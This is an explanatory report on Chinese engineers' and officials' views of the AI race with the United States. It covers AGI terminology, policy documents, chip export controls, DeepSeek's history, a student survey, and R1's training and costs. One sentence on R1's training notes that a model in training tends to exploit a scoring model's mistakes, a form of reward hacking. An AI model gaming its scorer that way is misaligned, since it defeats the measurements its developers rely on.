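# How Chinese AI engineers and the Chinese government see the AI race with the United States

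## What is being raced for, who the people are, and how their views can be known

Companies in China and the United States build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since the San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, American executives and officials have often spoken of a race between the two countries. They usually mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do.

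Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that it does not appear to be. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues that AGI is a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Both articles cite AI+, a government programme that promotes the use of AI across the economy. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as racing and partly about how to interpret Chinese documents.

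### Four aims under one word

"Winning the AI race" can mean matching the best American models. A company can want this because customers prefer the better product, without holding any view about AGI. Matching them also does not require going first. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) reports that Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, argued at a Beijing conference that Chinese teams quickly replicate a technical path once someone has shown that it works. This fast-follower strategy depends on another developer being ahead.

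The race can also mean leading the AI industry by a given date, an aim that the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted in 2017. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the government wanted to draw level with competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. China could hit such targets with cameras, factory software and robots. OpenAI has warned that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes this warning as an example of the AGI race story. The 2017 plan also set a target for 2030, but for the AI industry rather than AGI.

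Another aim is to stop depending on American technology. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told its leaders in April 2025 to master high-end chips and basic software, according to a translation of his speech by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Pursuing independence can make it harder to match American models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* recounts that when Washington relaxed its limits on the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. Chan takes this as a sign that Beijing is not in a hurry, since it would otherwise have bought every H200 it could get.

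American debate tends to assume that the aim is to reach AGI first. That goal makes sense for a country mainly if the first to get there gains an advantage that others cannot undo. Chan finds the belief in such a lasting advantage common in Washington but rare in Chinese discussion, where people more often expect to catch up even if the Americans get there first.

### Some technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier last year may be well behind it now. The capability gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one on a stated measure.

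Developers train and run these models using computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to compute through export controls, rules that limit the sale or rental of advanced chips and the sale of the machines that make them. The controls have reduced that access but not ended it. Practitioners whom Alvin Wang Graylin met in Shanghai in July 2026 estimated that chips from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, were roughly two generations behind the international leaders. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers therefore still train their frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

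Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The American developer Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of distilling its models on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation explains at most part of how close Chinese models have come to American ones, because the labs also publish technical work that American AI leaders recognise as new.

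### The Chinese term for AGI

Chinese officials and engineers use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The dispute is over the first two, *tongyong*, which can mean "general" or "general-purpose".

CSET's translators rendered *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "general purpose AI" in their English version of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), a Chinese news article about a prominent AI scientist. They reasoned that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable AI, without the suggestion of human-like thought that "AGI" carries. Official usage gives them some support. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body of about two dozen people, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A few months later the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase by contrasting it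 with specialised AI that performs one task. The industry ministry then made it a funding category alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, but the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips (as ChinaTalk notes), which is too few to build human-level AI.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, disagree. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. History is on their side too. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the very concept that a colleague, Ben Goertzel, was popularising in English as AGI. (Hannas and Chang had themselves avoided "AGI" in CSET's 2022 study of Chinese research, because they thought the English term ambiguous.)

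The *People's Daily* article is weaker evidence for the modest reading than it first appears. The passage Chan translates gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes a system that generalises as a person does and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. Such a system would be much more capable than a chatbot with several functions, though still well short of one that transforms the world.

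Probably no single translation of the Chinese term works everywhere. When Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination, he used the English letters. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has defined the term as human-level general ability and described a later superintelligence that improves itself and far surpasses people. The meaning is clear in such cases. A government text that uses the Chinese term without defining it, as the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does, shows an interest in general AI systems but leaves open how capable the drafters expect them to become.

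Even the English term "AGI" may mean something less ambitious in Chinese labs than in American ones. Graylin heard people across the Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and describe it as one long-term goal among several.

### The companies and their cities

Hangzhou, south-west of Shanghai, is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, and by July 2026 the company was partly state-owned. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world.

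Beijing has the largest cluster of AI companies. The start-ups Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, are there, as is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which runs the chatbot Doubao. MiniMax, a start-up that listed in Hong Kong at the start of 2026, is based in Shanghai. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops its Hunyuan models in Shenzhen, the southern city where Huawei also has its headquarters.

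These firms differ in outlook and in who funds them. In Afra Wang's interview *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), an engineer identified only as "H", who leads an open-source project at a large Chinese technology company, described Chinese AI as a set of overlapping circles. They are universities, big technology groups, state-backed standards bodies, research institutes, open-source foundations, start-ups with their investors, and DeepSeek in a circle of its own. In H's account, each puts its own interests first, and the government gets them to move in one direction.

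### Who makes policy, and which documents count

The Party leadership sets the direction, the State Council turns it into programmes, and the ministries below them compete. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace how the lead on AI policy passed from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which coordinated the 2017 plan, to the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content. They also describe how the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, then rose to challenge the Cyberspace Administration. The order in which agencies sign a regulation is one clue to their rank, and on the 2023 rules for generative AI the Cyberspace Administration signed first and the National Development and Reform Commission second.

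Foreign commentators often quote a Chinese document without saying how much it binds anyone. The political report that the general secretary delivers to the Party Congress every five years has the broadest authority. According to *How to Read a Party Congress Report*, all later plans must be based on it. But it is too general to settle much about AI, and a Five-Year Plan is more useful. The Party leadership issues recommendations, the government drafts the plan, and the national legislature adopts it. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, describes the current plan as a central guiding document through 2030 that signals both targets and the tools for reaching them. However, a Five-Year Plan covers the whole economy, and a passing phrase in it commits the government to far less than a numbered target or a named project does.

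The premier delivers the Government Work Report to the legislature every March. The report sets tasks for one year, and a slogan that first appears in it can become more important later, as AI+ did. The premier introduced AI+ in the 2024 report, and as late as July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a defined job. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes how the State Council issued a detailed programme that August and the Party then wrote AI+ into its recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan.

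According to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), the Politburo holds regular meetings about once a month to discuss policy proposals and review progress. It also holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, where members hear an invited expert on one subject. Party staff may put the speaker through three dress rehearsals. ChinaTalk concludes that the sessions are mostly used to broadcast views the leader has already formed, and sometimes to announce upcoming action. By April 2025 the Politburo had held two study sessions on AI, one that month and one in October 2018.

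Xi's speeches outrank those of any other official, and ministries and companies take their priorities from them. But the speeches come with no budget, and their wording is vague. At the April 2025 session, Xi urged the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage. The Jamestown Foundation's article treats this as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although Xi did not mention AGI and his words could also describe an ambition to lead in chips or robots.

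### What the evidence can and cannot show

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence about motives and the easiest to misread. Founders talk about AGI while they are raising money and hiring. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* transcribes remarks by Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, in which he says that most company people who use the term do so to attract funds and attention. Zhu is not neutral, since his institute promotes a rival route to AGI that needs less data. According to the same newsletter, many firms have no agreed definition of AGI, so a company's statements about it often reflect one executive's opinion.

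Officials, by contrast, have an incentive to play down the race. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in unrestrained international competition over AI. ChinaTalk suggests that this may be actual policy or may be meant to avoid alarming Washington, and the statement alone is not enough to tell which. Censorship and official supervision also limit what everyone else says, and the people who know most are the hardest for foreigners to question. According to Singer and Sheehan, by mid-2025 some DeepSeek employees had reportedly surrendered their passports, provincial authorities were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and the government had told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States.

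Local leaders' careers depend on jobs, tax base, innovation and social stability, so provincial leaders may announce an AGI initiative more to impress their superiors in Beijing than to describe what the province's laboratories are doing.

Spending is harder to fake than statements, but the announced totals can mislead. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI. ChinaTalk points out that this is $28 billion a year over five years, that it includes loans, bonds and insurance, and that it also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. Low spending is also hard to interpret, because a company that buys few chips may not believe in AI enough to buy more, or may be unable to find a seller.

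A national poll can't solve the problem of unrepresentative spokesmen, because it would almost never reach anyone on the core teams at AI developers. H put the teams at DeepSeek and Qwen at perhaps 100 to 200 people each. If all seven developers named above had teams of 200, that would make 1,400 people, about one in a million of China's population. A questionnaire sent to AI researchers works better, but the people who answer a foreign academic's email are self-selected, and they may doubt that their answers will stay anonymous.

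The remaining evidence is visitors' reports, which are vivid but come from small samples. H reads the American forum LessWrong, studied in California and speaks English at work for much of the day. Wang, who met H on a tour of Shenzhen with American technology writers, edited the conversation heavily and acknowledges that one person's views are limited evidence. An engineer who never meets foreign writers might see things differently. The visitors who toured Chinese labs in April 2026 faced the same difficulty.

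Hosts also want things from their guests. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists, and several people argued that labs with more chips would do more safety testing. They may be right, but they would have reason to say so even if they were wrong. Lab leaders there also said that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models. But that same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models. Graylin suggests that the labs had not yet heard about the plan, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. The lab leaders may also have been cautious in front of an American visitor.

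Outsiders cannot inspect classified military research, so they cannot rule out a secret state project. Chan doubts that one exists, partly because a government hiding such an effort would presumably stop the country's most famous founders from talking about AGI in public. Chan proposes watching whether Beijing imports every chip it can, takes over private data centres to pool their compute, or closes its open-weight models. Chan saw none of these signs in February 2026. The July reports concern the closing of open-weight models.

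## 2016 to 2024: From a state target for 2030 to the shock of ChatGPT

### AlphaGo and the leadership in Beijing

Chinese leaders made AI a national priority in 2016 and 2017. Accounts of why usually start with Go, a board game whose best players mostly come from China, Japan and South Korea. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol. In May 2017 Google brought a stronger version to Wuzhen, in eastern China, where it won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) quotes Ke as saying that the program had played much like a human the year before and now played like a god.

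Shortly before the first game, the authorities banned Chinese media from showing the match live. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reports that many Chinese internet users suspected the real reason was Google, whose logo was visible throughout the broadcasts. The company had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and cyberattacks. Another possible explanation is embarrassment at losing to a machine.

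The best evidence that AlphaGo changed policy comes from Paul Mozur's New York Times report *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Two unnamed professors who had advised the government on its AI plan told Mozur that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. They compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States into spending more on science. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) repeated the comparison two weeks later, citing the same professors. The investor Kai-Fu Lee also used it, in a passage that the Asia Society reprinted, but he was describing the mood in Beijing's technology district rather than among officials, so the claim about politicians rests mostly on the two professors.

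The dates fit the 2016 match better than the 2017 one. AI first appeared in the premier's annual work report in March 2017, two months before Ke lost. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reports that the government had added AI to its national science strategy through 2030 earlier that year.

Chinese officials were also watching the US government's plans for AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of Chinese defence writing, points to the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of late 2014, which Chinese analysts understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. It also points to two White House reports on AI from 2016, which Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was about to adopt a national AI strategy. So AlphaGo probably sped up a Chinese plan that would have come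 anyway.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan set targets for the size of the AI industry at each of its three deadlines, not only for 2030.

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
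| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The yuan figures are targets for the size of an industry, though readers sometimes mistake them for state spending. The State Council attached no overall budget to the plan. Mozur's two professors said a multibillion-dollar national programme was coming, and some local governments had already acted. Tianjin, a city near Beijing, had announced a $5 billion AI fund that June.

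The plan admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top researchers. Yet it also called for China to build a "first-mover advantage". Its drafters seem to have hoped that China could lead the next stage of AI even though it trailed in the current one.

The people who translated the plan disagreed on how seriously to take it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers contrasted the plan with the American Moon landing, which had one clear goal. He compared the plan to a child's list for Santa and thought the drafters had included some phrases only to placate rival ministries. On this reading, most of the aims were domestic, such as containing the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster added that the Ministry of Science and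 Technology, which was losing influence, had an interest in tying itself to AI. They expected private companies to do most of the leading, since companies had the data and could pay for the best people. Elsa Kania took the ambition more literally and thought China might surpass the United States.

### Whether the plan aimed at AGI

Hannas, Chang and colleagues argue in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) that the phrase "first-mover advantage", applied to AI, implies an ever-widening gap between the leader and everyone else, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. This is the reasoning behind a race to AGI. But the State Council did not give it, and a government can also want a first-mover advantage in industries where that reasoning doesn't apply, such as electric cars.

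The Jamestown Foundation traces a continuous line from "generalizable" intelligence in the 2017 plan to AGI as a goal of the Party. The plan's drafters did call for AI with strong powers of generalisation, and for systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". However, that last phrase concerns hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together. A person with a computer already exceeds human levels at many tasks, so this is a much more modest aim than building a machine that does so alone.

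The plan probably also uses the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The English version's list of research topics includes "common AI data models", which looks like a translation of it. If so, the drafters knew the idea and wanted scientists to study it, but they mentioned it at the end of one entry in a list of eight areas of theory and gave it no deadline or project of its own.

The plan is therefore evidence that the Chinese state was funding research into more general AI by 2017, but not that it had set out to build AGI by 2030. Hannas and colleagues are closer to this position than they first appear, because they call the plan aspirational and define general AI as software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence.

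### What military writers thought of the United States

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is the most systematic source on the views of Chinese strategists in this period. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined.

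According to the study, the writers admired American AI and wrote about catching up with it rather than overtaking it. Some thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use. Civilian assessments were similar. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* cites the Wuzhen Institute, a think tank with government connections, which judged in January 2018 that China lagged the United States on most AI indicators, including private investment and patents.

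These writers were worried as well as admiring. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, a co-author of the most cited article in the sample (on AlphaGo), argued that China had been able to catch up gradually in mechanised warfare and could do so in networked warfare. Hu feared that AI would be different, because a war might come before China had closed the gap. The American argument for racing also assumes that the loser could not close the gap, but Hu feared that China would be the loser, which can make catching up as urgent as winning.

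The sample is biased, since people who write articles about intelligent warfare tend to believe in it. Only a few urged caution, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could leave the army confused and less efficient. The word counts show only that the writers were preoccupied with the United States. The finding that they hoped to catch up rather than overtake depends on the researcher's reading of the texts. All the articles are public, so they do not show what the armed forces were planning in secret.

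### The chip controls of October 2022

Many American commentators believed instead that China was winning, and the same study argues that this belief helped bring about the export controls that the US Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022. The controls restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

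The limit on AI chips was based on both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The speed of data exchange matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, exceeded the limit. Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with slower connections, and sold it in China legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023.

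Self-reliance was already an official aim. The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, and Creemers noted at the time that Beijing regarded reliance on foreign technology as a security risk. Washington temporarily cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei from 2019. In his report at the opening of the Party Congress on 16 October 2022, nine days after the new controls, Xi called for victory in the battle for key core technologies. Party officials spend months drafting these reports, so he was almost certainly not responding to the new rules in that passage.

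Before the controls, a Chinese AI company could ignore the state of China's chip factories because it could buy from Nvidia. Now the factories' shortcomings limited how large a model the company could train, and buying Chinese chips, already a patriotic gesture, also became a way to reduce business risk. This made self-reliance urgent for engineers as well as planners.

The companies that had bought chips early were in the best position. The Chinese business magazine *Caijing* reported that at most five firms in China had more than 10,000 graphics chips in 2023, about the number that people in the industry thought necessary to train a large model from scratch. One of them was Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer.

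### ChatGPT and the Politburo

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls. Chinese companies already had large language models, the type of AI that ChatGPT runs on. Hannas and colleagues describe one that the search company Baidu built in 2021 with 260 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters the same year and said it wanted to create the world's leading general AI. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to quality, and no Chinese company had a product that caught on with the public as ChatGPT did.

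Liang later recalled that the Chinese technology world lacked confidence when ChatGPT came out, and that investors and big companies thought the gap was too large and chose to work on applications instead. His account is incomplete, because by mid-2024 China had seven well-known start-ups building large models, in addition to the big technology groups. In May 2023, Liang had predicted that large companies and start-ups would all have models within about a year, since OpenAI had shown the way and much of the method was public. Most of the Chinese companies that responded to ChatGPT by building models started by copying designs that others had published.

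On 28 April 2023, the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in a sentence that also told officials to foster an environment for innovation and guard against risks. This was at a regular meeting on the economy, and in the published summary the sentence appears close to instructions about electric vehicles and charging stations. The Politburo set no target and named no project. But five months after ChatGPT's release, the country's top leaders were using a term that had probably been deep in a list of research topics in 2017.

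In the same month, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Chinese leaders evidently wanted both the technology and control over it, and nothing in the April statement suggests that they were willing to give up control to move faster.

### Liang Wenfeng's explanation of DeepSeek

The fullest account of a Chinese founder's motives in these years comes from two interviews that Liang gave to Yu Lili, a journalist at the Chinese business publication Waves. The first, Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023), appeared just after the fund set up DeepSeek and was Liang's first public interview after more than a decade in business.

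Liang told Yu that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, and that the main motive was curiosity. He suspected that human thinking might be a process of language, in which people weave words in their heads. If so, human-like AI could emerge from a model trained on text, and he wanted to test this. He admitted he could not find a commercial reason for the work, and he did not mention rivalry with the United States as a reason either.

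High-Flyer's spending supports this account. The fund owned about 100 graphics chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2021, before ChatGPT and the chip controls, it invested 1 billion yuan in a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. Liang said OpenAI's GPT-3 had convinced him in 2020 that progress would need a great deal of compute. A hedge fund can use such chips to predict prices, but Liang said investing alone would have required only a few.

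The second interview, from July 2024, deals more with China's place in the world. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates it in full. Liang said that Chinese companies had grown used to letting others innovate and then making money from applications, and that a richer China ought to contribute instead of free-riding. He said that people often put the gap with the United States at one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed.

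This is a patriotic criticism of the fast-follower strategy, but not a call to beat the United States. Liang described DeepSeek's V2 model, which had impressed Silicon Valley researchers that spring, as quite ordinary by American standards. He thought it had surprised people because a Chinese company was joining in as a contributor. DeepSeek also published its methods, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied its training set-up to his own models. A company trying to secure a national lead would not normally help its American competitors this way.

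Liang also roughly estimated how far behind China was. He thought the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were less efficient. They might need twice as much again, or four times as much in total, because their models learned less from the same data. On that estimate, the chip controls were especially harmful because they restricted the supply of compute to developers who needed more of it. DeepSeek responded by redesigning its model. V2 used a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another, that needed only 5 to 13 percent of the memory of the usual design.

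When Yu asked about raising money, Liang replied that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek, so he did not have to rely on venture capitalists, whom he had found in 2023 to be wary of funding research. He said that Chinese industry as a whole lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, though companies such as ByteDance and Tencent had plenty of capital.

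DeepSeek may have been less short of chips than his remark suggested. ChinaTalk quotes a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that the company had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, several times the 10,000 A100s it acknowledged. Even with that many, it could still have wanted many more. His remark about money was also soon out of date. According to The Low Down, DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round in May 2026, with 40 percent of it from Liang himself.

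There are good reasons to believe what Liang said about AGI. In 2024 he was not seeking investors, and DeepSeek had given up the consumer products that its rivals were using to earn money. But talking about AGI could help him recruit, and he said openly that the hardest problems draw the best people. A bigger problem is that his views are poor evidence of what the other founders wanted, since Yu described DeepSeek as the only one of the seven start-ups to concentrate on research alone.

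### The student survey of April 2024

Liang said his staff were mostly new graduates, late-stage doctoral students and people a few years out of top universities. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, provide some evidence of opinion at two such universities. From 18 to 20 April 2024, they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited through online message boards open only to current students and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. About 60 percent of respondents were men.

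| Statement or proposal | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 7 | 12 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 | 6 | 9 |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35 | 43 | 21 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 33 | 18 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 64 | 19 |
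| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26 | 61 | 14 |

The last row is the only one directly about the United States. Corvino and Li interpret it as support for cooperation, which is probably correct for most respondents. But a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed with the statement. Support for cooperation also matches the official Chinese position, and the students had to supply their WeChat account names to be paid, so some may have given the answer that seemed safest. Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not rule this out. They did not ask whether China should try to overtake the United States, or whether it mattered which country built AGI first.

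The students were less worried than Americans. In a 2023 YouGov poll, around 60 percent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, while 35 percent of the students did a year later. However, the American poll covered the general public, and students at elite universities may be more optimistic about technology in any country.

Corvino and Li collected 1,028 answers, enough for a margin of error of about three percentage points in a random sample, but their sample was not random and was not limited to computing students. The survey can still show that the idea of AI surpassing people was familiar but contested at the universities where Chinese labs recruit. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, and were less likely to expect it to surpass people.

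Working engineers may not have shared this scepticism. Graduates who join a company whose stated goal is AGI have probably thought about the question more than most of their classmates and are more likely to believe that AGI can be built. The survey also came nine months before DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot show how a Chinese success changed engineers' confidence.

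## 2025: DeepSeek's success and the dispute over whether Beijing is racing to AGI

### How DeepSeek trained R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had announced a reasoning model, o1, the previous September but had not published its training method. DeepSeek released R1's parameters and explained its training method in a paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

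The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Guo and colleagues started from V3, a language model DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. A program compared the model's final answers to maths problems with the known ones, and ran its code for programming problems through a set of tests. The model also earned points for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but the team did not score the reasoning itself. They avoided using a second AI model to score answers, because a model in training tends to learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

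The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the team compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that a right answer earns one point. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Each training step makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, by a limited amount. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on a model that can already solve hard problems occasionally.

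The first product of this training, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although nobody had given it examples of this. The change was partly due to the team's choices, since scores and answer lengths both jumped when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English, which made its answers hard to read. To make the final R1, DeepSeek trained V3 on readable examples, rewarded it for staying in one language and added a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety.

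R1 was roughly as good as o1. DeepSeek listed scores for both models on 11 measures, and o1 was ahead on six, according to the research group Epoch AI. R1 scored slightly higher on the AIME (79.8 percent against 79.2) but much lower on a test of factual knowledge (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very thin one.

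### What the 6 million dollars paid for

The widely quoted cost of under $6 million was for training V3 rather than R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying the hours V3's training took on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. (Like the A800, the H800 had slower connections to comply with the export controls.) DeepSeek later published a cost for R1, calculated the same way.

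| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

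The reported cost is credible for what it covers. Some commentators accused DeepSeek of hiding the true cost, so Epoch AI estimated how much computation it takes to train a model of V3's size on that much text. To finish in the reported time, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed to run at only about 23 percent of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for such a model.

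However, the table leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for a few weeks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They put the total for servers at about $1.6 billion. These are outsiders' estimates, and the companies also used the chips for trading, so nobody can attribute the whole sum to R1. A competitor with the finished method might have repeated the training for about $6 million, but developing that method required a company with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

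R1 was also a smaller advance than the reaction to it suggested. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, and OpenAI had already announced results for o3, the much stronger successor to o1. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek caught up quickly because reasoning was a new technique with easy early gains, and they expected the gap to widen as developers spent more on reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in compute efficiency.

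DeepSeek may also have benefited from its rivals' models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they say DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the last part of V3's main training. Patel and colleagues believed some of the training data came from OpenAI's models.

### How R1 changed expectations in China

Investors quickly revised their views. RTHK's *President Xi attends gathering on private enterprises* (2025) reports calls for a general upward repricing of Chinese assets. ChinaTalk cites Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist who said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI, a year after he had dismissed believers in it as delusional.

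Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending from 2015 to 2024. Alibaba had probably been preparing the budget before R1 appeared, but R1 made it easier to defend to shareholders. State-led funds put more money into Zhipu in March.

Some executives doubted that AGI was near. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, said that the best existing AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. The start-up 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, had already pulled back from developing its own foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. The most visible result of R1's success was that companies rushed to use the model rather than build a better one, adding it to products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners.

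### The government's first reactions

On the afternoon of R1's release, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang was collecting comments on the draft Government Work Report. Geopolitechs notes that he was the only guest from a language-model company and that the others included bankers, a robotics expert and a champion gymnast. Officials must have invited him before R1 became famous, so they had probably noticed V3 or DeepSeek's earlier work.

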